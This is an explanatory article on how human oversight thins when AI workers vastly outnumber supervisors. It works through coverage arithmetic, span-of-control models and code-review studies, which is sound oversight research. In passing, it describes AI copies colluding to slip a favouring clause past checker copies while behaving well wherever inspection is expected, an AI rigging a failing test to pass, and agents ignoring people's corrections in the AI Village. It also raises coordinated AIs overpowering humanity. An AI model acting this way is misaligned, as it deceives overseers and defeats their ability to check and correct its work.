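# Loss of oversight when human-level AI workers vastly outnumber human supervisors

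## What oversight means when AI workers outnumber supervisors

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of responsible people to see what AI systems do, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. Much of the writing on losing this ability concerns systems cleverer than their supervisors. Oversight can also fail with systems no cleverer than a competent employee if an organisation runs thousands of them and only a few people answer for the results. A person could judge any single piece of the work, but nobody would look at most of it.

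Parts of the software industry are approaching this arrangement. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code at the AI company Anthropic. At the top step, hundreds to thousands of AI agents run at once, other AI starts most of them, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny placed Anthropic one step below and working to move up. Most organisations are further back. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in several industries and found that few deliberately build systems of connected agents, with coding the main exception. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists the number of agents an expert can reliably oversee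 as an open research question.

### The terms

An AI worker is one running copy of an AI system that does work an organisation would otherwise employ a person to do. Counting AI workers is harder than counting staff because one system can run as many copies at once, and a copy can start further copies and give them parts of its task. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of legal liability, argues that the law will need some way to divide AI systems into discrete agents with stable goals. The running copy is the useful unit for supervision because each copy produces its own work.

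"Human-level" means about as able as a competent human professional at a given task, and no more able. The definition applies to each task separately, so a system might be human-level at drafting leases but hopeless at negotiating them.

A supervisor is a person who is responsible for the work of AI workers and has the authority to correct or stop it. The authority matters as much as the responsibility. Reid and colleagues warn of arrangements in which people can approve an agent's actions but cannot meaningfully intervene.

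Review, the examination of one piece of finished or proposed work, is one means of oversight, alongside reading logs, setting alarms and keeping the power to undo what a worker has done. Someone who clicks "approve" on 400 requests a day has nominally carried out 400 reviews but may have provided no oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do, though, as Bodkin and colleagues note, it leaves the depth of that understanding vague.

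### Too hard to judge, or too much to judge

Suppose an AI worker drafts a contract whose payments depend on a financial model that the company's lawyer cannot follow. Even with a month to study it, the lawyer could not tell whether the contract is sound. Now suppose AI workers draft 50,000 ordinary supply contracts in a year, each of which the lawyer could check properly in half an hour. Checking them all would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. More time or more lawyers would make it possible to check the ordinary contracts, but would not help with the first contract, because nobody in the office understands it.

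*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same distinction for AI trained with human ratings. It classes the errors people make because they have limited time, attention or care as tractable, and their inability to evaluate difficult work as fundamental. A tractable error has a remedy, but someone still has to pay for that remedy 50,000 times.

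Reid and colleagues call the two failures "oversight saturation" and "oversight illegibility". In their account, saturation sets in without obvious signs and can be under way long before any particular error gets through. Reviewers come to trust the output and stop maintaining their own understanding of the task, repeated approval requests make them less careful, and in time they may lose the skills needed to check the work.

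The distinction is not sharp, because a hurried reviewer can end up no better informed than one who never had the full facts. A person who could judge any one piece of work might also be unable to judge the whole. Each of the 50,000 contracts might be sound while together they commit the company to deliver more steel than it can buy. Reid and colleagues describe harms of this kind, which arise from many individually reasonable actions and have no decisive step for an investigator to find.

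### How "scalable oversight" changed its meaning

Researchers usually call this problem "scalable oversight", a term that originally referred to scarce human attention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that cleans offices. Its designers want the result that would please a user who had spent a few hours inspecting the room. Such a user could judge the cleaning well, but nobody has hours to spend on every training example. The designers therefore use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot trained on that signal can score well by hiding the mess.

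Amodei and colleagues asked how to make the best use of a "limited oversight budget". Their main proposal was to show the robot its true score on only a small share of its attempts. From those attempts, the robot would learn which easily observed signals predicted the true score, and when. As a first experiment, they suggested revealing the score on a random 10% of attempts to see whether the system still learned nearly as fast.

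Later work focused more on AI systems whose abilities exceed those of their supervisors. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) starts with designers' limited resources, then argues that with sufficiently general AI the issue becomes one of safety, because people may be unable to tell whether the system is deceiving them. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

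Their experiment gave non-specialists an unreliable chat assistant and two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. People working with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36. The sample was small, with five participants per task, and the researchers excluded one from each group for doing too well unaided. In one task, participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The researchers used this lack of time to stand in for a lack of skill, which blurs the difference between volume and difficulty.

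The newer meaning has since influenced how people read the older paper. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits the 2016 paper with asking how to supervise AI that may be too capable for its evaluators to assess, but the office robot poses a different problem. Other works include both meanings. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, traces scalable oversight to the cost of frequent human evaluation and, separately, to the complexity of what AI systems do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that even if people could determine whether any given action was acceptable, doing so for every action would cost too much.

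Bodkin and colleagues argue that the quantity of AI output is in danger of overwhelming human oversight "long before" AI produces work beyond expert understanding, and they know of no research on extending human oversight to cover such quantities. This is a forecast, which they support with data on code review in open-source projects and with remarks from people inside AI laboratories. In one of these, an OpenAI researcher posting as "roon" said that people were still reading the code as recently as one or one and a half model generations earlier. Another reason to take the forecast seriously is that a company can double its AI workers by renting more computers, while a jump in ability usually takes a new model.

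### Why some designers would hold AI to human level

One way to keep AI work from becoming too hard to judge is to build AI that is never better than a person. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) proposed deliberately limiting a system to human ability. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the London start-up Conjecture, pursues the same goal by calling for AI that reasons as a person would, with as little computation as possible that nobody understands. A chess program, for example, would win the way a strong human player wins. The system's failures would be familiar, because people know roughly where human reasoning goes wrong. Existing laws and regulations, which tacitly assume actors of human ability, would still fit. A reviewer could also follow the reasoning behind any single piece of work.

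Researchers disagree about whether training AI to imitate people limits it to human ability. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) holds that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) sees no reason to expect pure imitation to go further. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) counters that developers train models on nearly everything people have written, not on one person, and then give them tools that no person can match. It adds that replication alone might carry imitators past human capability. If the argument about training data is right, even a single copy could exceed the limit. The replication argument applies even if no single copy can, because it concerns what the copies can do together. The 2018 paper also leaves room for the replication argument, since it allows that imitators can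 gain by doing what people do faster and more reliably.

Capping the AI workers' ability keeps each contract simple enough for the lawyer to check, but it doesn't limit how many contracts arrive. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) addresses numbers with a separate rule, listing "avoiding autonomous agents or swarms" alongside its limits on ability, and it keeps a person in the loop. A designer who adopted the cap but dropped that rule could run as many workers as the available computers allowed. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* puts that number at several hundred million for the first human-level system.

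### What unseen work can hide

Unseen work can hide honest mistakes, gradual drift from what people wanted, and deliberate wrongdoing by many copies together. These leave different traces.

Mistakes are the easiest to recognise. If a worker misreads a template and leaves the liability limit out of 300 contracts, anyone who opens one can see the gap. But mistakes can also spread. Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, an experiment in which AI agents have their own computers and share a chat and a file system. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model referred to a 93-person contact list that did not exist. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for four days. People recognised the mistake and repeatedly told the agents that there was no list,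 but this did not correct them, and the search continued until someone stepped in and ended it.

Drift consists of steps that each look acceptable. AI workers might lengthen payment terms by a day or two every month because customers then sign sooner. No single contract is wrong, so to notice the drift, a reviewer would have to compare this month's contracts with last year's and remember what the company had wanted. Bodkin and colleagues cite other researchers' term for this in software, "agentic entropy", which describes drift that reviewing individual code changes fails to capture.

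Copies of an AI might also collude, with some adding a contract clause that favours an outsider and the copies that check contracts letting it pass. Finding no problems in a sample of contracts would reassure a supervisor less about collusion than about mistakes, because colluding copies could behave well wherever they expected inspection.

The evidence for this danger is also the thinnest. *Intelligent AI Delegation* judges that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that copies of one system could collude because they are likely to share the same goals. That paper is about superintelligence, but its argument depends more on shared goals than on great intelligence. Cold Takes argues that AIs with only human-level abilities could overpower humanity if they coordinated, but it assumes the coordination and leaves the reasons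 for it to other essays.

Some known behaviour doesn't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. For example, an AI worker that rigs a failing test so that it passes has done more than make a mistake, but it can do this without sharing a plan with other copies.

### How AI workers differ from human staff

Organisations have long managed people whose work the boss never sees. Reid and colleagues think much of what they have learned carries over to AI workers, including narrow permissions, audit trails and the rule that nobody both initiates and approves an important action. Other practices depend on facts about people that aren't true of AI workers.

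- Copies are identical. A flaw in the shared design turns up in every worker at once, whereas independently minded employees tend to make different mistakes. A correction to the design reaches every copy too.
- They work at machine speed. A failure can run through a system before a person can intervene, and procedures for passing problems up to a manager assume a human pace.
- They have no wage or career. Dismissal and personal liability do not deter a worker that may exist only for the length of one task.
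- Their logs can be complete. An organisation can record every action, message and intermediate result, which it could never do with an office full of people. The record may still lie scattered across many copies, and the reasoning a model writes down does not always match how it reached its answer.

Identical copies could also make oversight within a firm easier. *What fully automated firms will look like* notes that a human chief executive doesn't have the capacity to oversee 200,000 employees directly, and imagines copies of one AI executive doing it instead, down to reviewing every change to the company's software. Inside such a firm, the principal-agent problem, in which the party doing the work has different aims from the party delegating it and knows more about how it was done, would disappear. The essay gives this picture a 25% chance of being roughly right. It also concedes that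 the problem would get worse between the AI executives, who would know everything, and the shareholders, who would know roughly nothing. Human supervisors would be in the same position as the shareholders, and agreement among the copies would help them only if what the copies agreed on was what the supervisors wanted.

### Why current models are an imperfect test

Current AI models exceed experts in some fields and fall short of competent professionals in others, sometimes within a single job. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's research agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models), according to the company's own figures. The forecast that oversight will fail first because of the volume of work therefore cannot hold everywhere. Where models already outdo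 experts, supervisors face the difficulty of overseeing models more capable than they are.

Evidence from current models mixes the effects of volume and ability. When a reviewer passes a faulty piece of AI-written code, there may have been too much code to read, or the fault may have been too subtle. The model may also have been worse at the task than a professional, and so produced more faults for the reviewer to catch. To help separate these causes, Reid and colleagues suggest having people evaluate past cases with enough time and resources, then comparing the results with what overseers catch under a normal working load. Faults that people find only when they have enough time were missed because of volume, while faults that they miss either way, and that come to light only later, point to difficulty.

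## Calculating how much AI work supervisors can check

Working out that the lawyer would need 25,000 hours took a single multiplication. A slightly longer calculation gives the largest share of an AI workforce's output that its supervisors could review:

1. Add up the work the AI workers produce, in human-equivalent hours. One such hour is the amount a competent professional would get done in an hour, however long the AI worker takes over it.
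2. Multiply that total by the checking cost, which is the time a person needs to check a piece of work as a fraction of the time a person would need to do it. This gives the hours it would take to check everything.
3. Add up the hours that supervisors can spend checking.
4. Divide the hours available by the hours needed. The answer is the maximum review coverage. Anything above 100% is spare time.

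Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI workers day and night, each at a person's pace. Together they produce 240,000 human-equivalent hours of work a day. If checking an hour of work takes ten minutes, checking everything would take 40,000 hours a day. The company has 100 supervisors, and each can check work for six hours a day before tiredness and other duties get in the way, which gives a total of 600 hours. Dividing 600 by 40,000 gives a coverage of 1.5%.

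In symbols, if N workers each produce h human-equivalent hours, the checking cost is c, and M supervisors each check for s hours, then:

maximum coverage = (M × s) / (N × h × c)

Real coverage would be lower because the calculation assumes that supervisors lose no time between pieces and check each piece only once. If a fifth of the pieces fail and come back for a second check of the same length, coverage drops to 1.25%.

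A company can also make its coverage look better by counting pieces of work instead of hours. If the average piece represents two hours of work, the AI workers finish 120,000 pieces a day. Supervisors who picked only half-hour pieces could review 7,200 a day, which is 6% of the pieces but still 1.5% of the work.

### Which input matters most

The table changes one input of the example at a time.

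| Change to the example | Hours needed to check everything | Hours available | Maximum coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 600 | 1.5% |
| Supervisors check for 8 hours, not 6 | 40,000 | 800 | 2% |
| 200 supervisors | 40,000 | 1,200 | 3% |
| Checking takes half the time of doing | 120,000 | 600 | 0.5% |
| Checking takes one sixtieth of the time of doing | 4,000 | 600 | 15% |
| AI workers are five times as fast | 200,000 | 600 | 0.3% |
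| 1,000 AI workers | 4,000 | 600 | 15% |
| 100,000 AI workers | 400,000 | 600 | 0.15% |

The formula only multiplies and divides, so doubling any input either doubles or halves coverage. Supervisors can hardly work longer days. The company has more room to hire, but full coverage would take 6,667 supervisors, or two for every three AI workers. Doing the work without AI would take 30,000 people working eight-hour days, so the company would still save labour if it checked everything, though much less than it had hoped.

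The number of AI workers and their speed have no such ceiling, so the volume of work is the input most likely to ruin coverage. The only input that could change enough to offset it is the time needed to check each hour of work. For 100 supervisors to check everything in the example, that time would have to fall to nine seconds, or one four-hundredth of an hour. Some kinds of work allow this. If an AI worker writes a mathematical proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, a person mainly has to confirm that the theorem is the one people wanted to prove. Most work has no equivalent of Lean, and even in mathematics much of the output is ordinary prose that somebody has to read. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a batch of AI-generated mathematics on October 6. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts,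 after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others.

In the example, each AI worker's daily output takes four hours to check, so a supervisor with six hours a day to spend on it has time for the output of 1.5 AI workers. The share of output a supervisor can check is 1.5 divided by the number of AI workers per supervisor, which is 15% with ten workers, 1.5% with a hundred, and 0.15% with a thousand.

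### Where hundreds of millions of copies would come from

Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the computers that trained the model can run a great many copies. Holden Karnofsky used this fact on Cold Takes in 2022 to estimate that there could be several hundred million human-level AI workers.

Karnofsky took the figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that forecasts AI's computing needs from "biological anchors" such as the human brain. The estimate assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP every second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds. A year has about 32 million seconds, so that is roughly 300 million years of work by one copy, or one year of work by 300 million copies. Karnofsky compares the 300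 million copies to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, but this understates their labor because they can run 24 hours a day. If each works at a person's pace, they do as much work in a year as 1.3 billion people working 2,000 hours each.

Both inputs are uncertain. The computing assumed for running the AI workers is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and changing only this input to the central estimate would cut the workforce to 30 million. The computing assumed for training is about ten times Cotra's central estimate of what will be available in 2036, the year in which Karnofsky sets the example. Cutting that by a factor of ten as well would leave 3 million. Karnofsky points out that using all of Cotra's central assumptions would instead raise the number, because they imply a later and much larger training run. Even 3 million AI workers would need 2 million supervisors for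 full coverage at the example's rates.

The estimate also treats human-level AI as a single system from one huge training run. Karnofsky calls this a simplification and says the report was setting bounds, not predicting how such AI would arrive. The total is in copy-years, so the number of copies running at once depends on how long the training took. If it took three months, the same computers could run 1.2 billion copies, but only for three months.

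One critic of the estimate noted that 10^30 FLOP would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's annual output, so the first such system might well need a government to pay for it. The critic also doubted that anyone could manage hundreds of millions of new workers within a year, or find uses for them all. AI workers can design a medicine quickly, but the company still has to make it, test it on patients and get it past a regulator. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone would run 300 million copies in the first year. They matter less for oversight, because supervisors could check only 1.5% of the work even with 10,000 copies.

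Real models have departed from Karnofsky's picture in several ways. Developers keep training while they run copies, instead of finishing training and then turning all their computers over to the copies. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that when the company set a large group of agents to work on a mathematical problem in September 2026, it was still training the model they ran on, and it moved them to a newer version partway through.

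Copies also produce text far faster than anyone types. The agents on that problem produced about 130 billion tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word) in 88 hours. If 10,000 agents were running throughout, each would have produced around 40 tokens a second. Much of this text is reasoning that a person would do silently, so the token count doesn't convert directly into hours of human work.

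Price is another limit. The Rundown AI reports that each day in October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time at list prices, and the average researcher's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays. That works out to a little over $50 per hour of agent time. The estimate is rough because it mixes a median with an average, and OpenAI's own costs may be well below its list prices. But at anything like that price, an outside customer would have to consider whether another thousand AI workers were worth paying for.

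### How many agents people run now

The September run is the most lopsided case on record. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI divided its agents into groups that could send messages among themselves, and the group that found the answer had about 10,000 agents running at once. They sent 2.7 million messages. A smaller effort on a related problem took nearly 100 agents and about 50 hours.

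Nobody could have followed the larger group's work by reading it. At 250 words a minute, reading the 130 billion tokens would take 6.5 million hours, or about 30 years for the example's 100 supervisors. Reading only the messages, at ten seconds each, would take them twelve and a half days, and the whole run lasted less than four. The company says it kept the agents isolated and monitored them throughout. People also steered the work by moving agents between problems and passing useful findings from one group to another. Checking the result was much easier. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, translated the proof into Lean and verified it in 17 hours. This shows that the proof is correct, but not what the 10,000 agents did while working on it.

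Everyday ratios are far lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer hours than people worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000. By October, the agents' total had reached 5.7 workdays per researcher, and more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Some researchers spent as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen.

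If an hour of an agent's running time produced one human-equivalent hour of work, 5.7 workdays of running time would produce 45.6 hours of work, and checking it all would take 7.6 hours. The average OpenAI researcher would need nearly the entire working day to do this. One who set aside two hours would cover 26%. People at the company may be willing to increase the amount of AI work per human supervisor. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, which would also remove 40% of the people who could check the agents' work.

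Outside the AI companies, most people still run very few agents. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* analysed 30 days of Claude Code usage data. At their busiest, 84% of users had one or two agents running at once, and only 4.7% had four or more. Even people who sometimes ran several spent over 80% of their active time with one. Jellyfish Research suggests that attention limits how many agents people run, because a person who directs agents by typing to them can deal with only one at a time while the others wait. Temporal's survey *How engineers use AI agents today* found a higher median of five agents and an average of 10.7, but it asked about the respondent's whole team, and a few very large answers, including one of 256, pulled up the average.

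### Why it is better to count output

Much of the gap between these sources comes from what they count as an agent. Jellyfish Research counts the sessions a user has open and cannot detect agents that those sessions start, while OpenAI includes them. If an engineer opens two sessions and each starts ten helpers, Jellyfish Research would count two agents and OpenAI would count 22, though the amount of work to check is the same.

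Even with an agreed definition, the number of agents is a poor guide to the amount of work. A shop might have five AI workers that decide on refunds, each handling 300 requests an hour. If a person needs five minutes per request, the five AI workers do the work of 125 people. The shop would have far more to check than a laboratory with 5,000 agents that together produce one computer-checked proof.

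Running time is a better measure, but it still counts activity. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the August figure of 3.1 workdays meant 24.8 hours of running time for each human workday, including the running time of agents that other agents had started. This does not mean that the agents did three days' worth of research, because some of those hours go into failed attempts. OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, and a person or another system still has to check which ones succeeded. Spending is easy to look up, but it changes whenever prices change.

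Human-equivalent hours avoid most of these problems but require some guesswork. OpenAI already estimates them for its coding agent, Codex, by having an AI model read a sample of sessions and judge how long a person would need for each request. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 25.6% of individual users in the sample had requested at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours. The company warns that the estimates indicate a direction, not an exact value. An organisation could test its own estimates by timing staff as they do a few dozen randomly chosen tasks themselves and check a few dozen others. This would also show how long checking takes, which most organisations would otherwise have to guess.

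Besides checking finished work, supervisors sometimes have to intervene while agents are still working. OpenAI found that over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. An estimate of the hours available for checking therefore has to exclude the time supervisors spend on interventions.

### Older estimates of one person's limit

Management writers were trying to calculate how many workers one person can supervise long before computers. In 1933 the consultant V. A. Graicunas argued that a manager has to keep track of relationships as well as people, and that relationships multiply much faster. Take a manager with two subordinates, Ann and Ben. The manager has a relationship with each of them, which makes two. Ann's dealings with Ben and Ben's with Ann add two more. Graicunas also counted the manager's dealings with Ann when Ben is there,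 and with Ben when Ann is there, for a total of six. For n subordinates the formula is:

relationships = n × (2^(n−1) + n − 1)

Five subordinates give 100 relationships, and twelve give 24,708. Graicunas concluded that a manager should have at most five subordinates, and usually four.

The formula counts every possible relationship, even those that take none of the manager's time. It gives a brief chat in a corridor the same weight as a year-long quarrel. Graicunas derived it from logic, not from watching managers at work. For 10,000 AI workers it gives a number more than 3,000 digits long, which is too large to be useful. The agents in OpenAI's run used only a small share of their possible connections. Ten thousand agents can form about 100 million pairs of sender and recipient, so if each of the 2.7 million messages went to one agent, fewer than 3% of those pairs were used. AI workers that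 handle separate contracts and never communicate have hardly any relationships to supervise.

Graicunas was right, though, that some of a supervisor's work involves the interactions between workers. The coverage calculation leaves this out. A supervisor who checked every supply contract separately would reach 100% coverage and could still miss the overcommitment on steel.

Robotics researchers took a more practical approach. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate at once. It depends on how long a robot can be left alone before its performance drops too far, and how long the operator then needs to put it right:

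fan-out = (time left alone / time needing attention) + 1

The extra one is the robot the operator is currently dealing with. An AI worker that can work alone for 60 minutes and then needs ten minutes of checking has a fan-out of seven.

That seems to contradict the earlier example, where checking takes just as long but each supervisor can oversee one and a half AI workers. Most of the difference comes from working hours. Fan-out applies while the operator is at the desk, but the AI workers in the example keep working for the other 18 hours of the day, so their supervisor returns each morning to a backlog of finished work.

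Fan-out also assumes that machines need attention one at a time. When two need it at once, one has to wait, and the operator needs time to recall what each was doing. Mary Cummings and colleagues later added these delays to the time each machine needs attention. An extra five minutes per check would cut the AI worker's fan-out from seven to five.

A bigger problem is that fan-out can overstate how much work a supervisor can check as AI workers become able to run for longer. Suppose one works alone for eight hours and its supervisor still spends ten minutes on the result. Fan-out rises from 7 to 49, but only because the supervisor leaves most of the work unchecked. Properly checking eight hours' work takes 80 minutes at the example's rate, which brings fan-out back to 7.

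Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, puts the limit at "perhaps fewer than ten" agents and wants governments to outlaw large swarms, but gives no calculation for that limit. At the example's rates, ten AI workers running day and night produce work that takes 40 hours to check each day, so one supervisor would leave 85% of it unchecked. But ten agents that work only when asked, on tasks with good automatic tests, might be easy to manage.

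Most human managers have spans of control close to Davenport's limit. The average American manager had 12 direct reports in 2026, nearly double the number in 2013, according to *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which credits the data to both the Bureau of Labor Statistics and Gallup. A new AI engineering division at Meta has 50 employees per manager, about twice what people once considered the outer limit.

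Managing 12 people is a different job from managing 12 AI workers. People need coaching, appraisals and someone to argue for their promotions. AI workers need none of these, but they can run day and night, so they produce more work to check. Twelve employees on eight-hour days produce work that takes 16 hours to check, so a manager who spent six hours a day checking could cover 37.5% of it. For 12 AI workers running day and night, the figure is 12.5%. At Meta's ratio, a manager could check at most 9% of what 50 engineers do, and presumably the company expects the engineers to check the rest themselves.

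## Measuring what happens to human review as volume rises

The coverage calculation gives the most that supervisors could check. Measuring what they actually check requires records, and software projects keep unusually good ones. A developer or AI worker who wants to change a program submits the proposed change as a pull request, which somebody normally reviews before merging it into the main version. The project's history records who reviewed each request, when, and what they wrote.

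Researchers have used these histories to follow five measures:

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Review coverage | Share of pull requests that at least one person other than the author reviewed | A glance counts as much as an hour's work |
| Substantive share | Share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | A careful reader who finds nothing wrong may write nothing |
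| Silent approvals | Share of pull requests that people approved without a comment | Careful reading and no reading look the same |
| Load per reviewer | Pull requests divided by the number of people reviewing | Pull requests vary greatly in size |
| Comments per thousand lines | Reviewers' comments relative to the amount of code | Long, machine-generated files lower it |

An organisation needs several of these measures at once. If a team's reviewers used to comment on 40 of every 100 pull requests and now comment on five, but still approve all 100, review coverage stays at 100%.

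### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests each merged per month within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and put no limit on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The study separates human reviews from bot reviews, which made up about 38% of the review records.

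The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and about 90% of them came from AI, according to its own labels. It had only 1.5 times as many human reviewers, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to about 84%.

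The remaining human review also became less thorough. Reviewers commented on about 39% of all pull requests at first and about 21% by the end. The share approved without comment stayed at roughly half. These percentages understate the change because the total had tripled. The next table applies them to 100 pull requests before the target and the 310 that replaced them.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
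|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved silently | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers together commented on more pull requests than before, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Substantive review therefore grew only about as fast as the number of reviewers. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so a typical approval covered more code.

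Human review declined for everything the company produced. To check whether reviewers were neglecting AI's work in particular, He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-labelled ones were no less likely to get a human review after the target was in place, and they drew about 9% more comments.

Overall merge times would have given managers the wrong impression. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours, and then the delays shortened. For pull requests that received a substantive review, however, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before volume took off. Careful review was still slower than before, but the company was sending more work around it. Late in the period, the company also began letting AI review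 and automatic approval replace human review on some pull requests, so part of the fall in coverage was a choice.

This is one enthusiastic company, but Anthropic has also reported a low share of substantive reviews. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 16% of the company's own pull requests used to receive substantive review comments. Its engineers' code output had grown by 200% in a year, and the company says that developers are stretched thin and that many reviews are skims. It does not give the share from before that growth, so we can't tell from the 16% how far review had fallen.

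After Anthropic introduced a team of AI agents to review nearly every pull request, the share with substantive comments rose to 54%. People still decide whether to approve. That figure includes the agents' comments, though, and a company that combined them with people's comments could report a threefold improvement in review while its people read no more than before. To measure human oversight, a company has to count people's comments separately, however good the agents' comments are.

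### What a flat revert rate shows

When a change turns out badly, developers can undo it by merging another pull request, called a revert. Reverts fell slightly as a share of the company's pull requests. He and colleagues would have expected that share to grow if thinner review had let through much more bad code. Each developer made about 1.4 times as many reverts at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, but pull requests of all kinds grew 1.8 times.

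They also found that, in the week after merging AI-labelled code, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (the store of a project's code) than developers who had merged other code. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature there. These developers seem to have been busier in general, with no sign that they spent a larger share of their time on repairs.

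These results count against a sudden collapse in quality. They also fit the possibility that many of the lost reviews were never worth much. A colleague who silently approves a ten-line change may rarely catch anything. The AI reviewers may also have caught some faults before the code was merged.

But a revert happens only after somebody notices a fault, and fewer people can notice one when fewer read the code. A security hole could stay in the program for years without anyone reverting the change that introduced it. So the revert rate, which might be used to judge whether human attention has declined, depends partly on that attention.

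Developers can also fix a bug without undoing the original change. At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker and could not tell whether these fixes were for old bugs or new ones. Their data also leave out service failures.

Slow damage is even harder to detect from reverts. Code can work well but be so tangled that every later change takes more work. The engineers responsible for a system may gradually lose track of how it works, and nobody notices until something breaks. When many individually sound changes combine to cause harm, there is no single change to revert.

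### Review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues studied public records from 2,135 open-source repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub, belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents were in use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. To treat old and new pull requests alike, they counted only what happened within eight weeks of each one's creation.

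The researchers identified AI involvement by the traces that coding tools leave, such as a line in the change description, a bot's account name or a label on the code branch. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests carried such a trace. The true share must be higher, because some tools leave none. A group described as not using AI therefore contains plenty of AI-written code.

Bodkin and colleagues also separated out 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter of the study. These accounts appear to use automation to submit work in bulk, but the researchers selected them by volume alone and did not examine their submissions.

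| | Early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review coverage, no detected AI | 77–78% | 79% |
| Review coverage, detected AI | none detected | 71% |
| Review coverage, very high-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% |
| Comments per thousand lines, no detected AI | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Comments per thousand lines, detected AI | none detected | 1.4 |

Overall, the share of pull requests that got a human review fell from roughly 76% to 68%, though it hardly changed for the largest group, ordinary accounts with no detected AI. Pull requests with detected AI were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get a human review. Very high-volume accounts had always received less review, and by June 2026 people reviewed only a fifth of the pull requests these accounts merged. Over the same period, these accounts' share of all merged pull requests rose from about 5% to 15%.

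The gap between AI and other work depends on the averaging method. The figures in the table count every pull request equally, so a few very busy repositories heavily influence them. Bodkin and colleagues also calculated coverage for each repository and averaged the results, giving more weight to repositories with more core contributors. By this measure, coverage in June 2026 was 78% both with and without detected AI. This suggests that the eight-point gap comes mostly from a few busy projects that use AI heavily and review lightly. In a typical project, reviewers seem to look at AI-assisted work about as often as other work.

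The drop in comments holds up under more of these checks. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level for work without detected AI, and were at 36% of that level for work with detected AI. The calculation includes only pull requests that a person reviewed, so it shows how thin those reviews were but not how much work went unreviewed.

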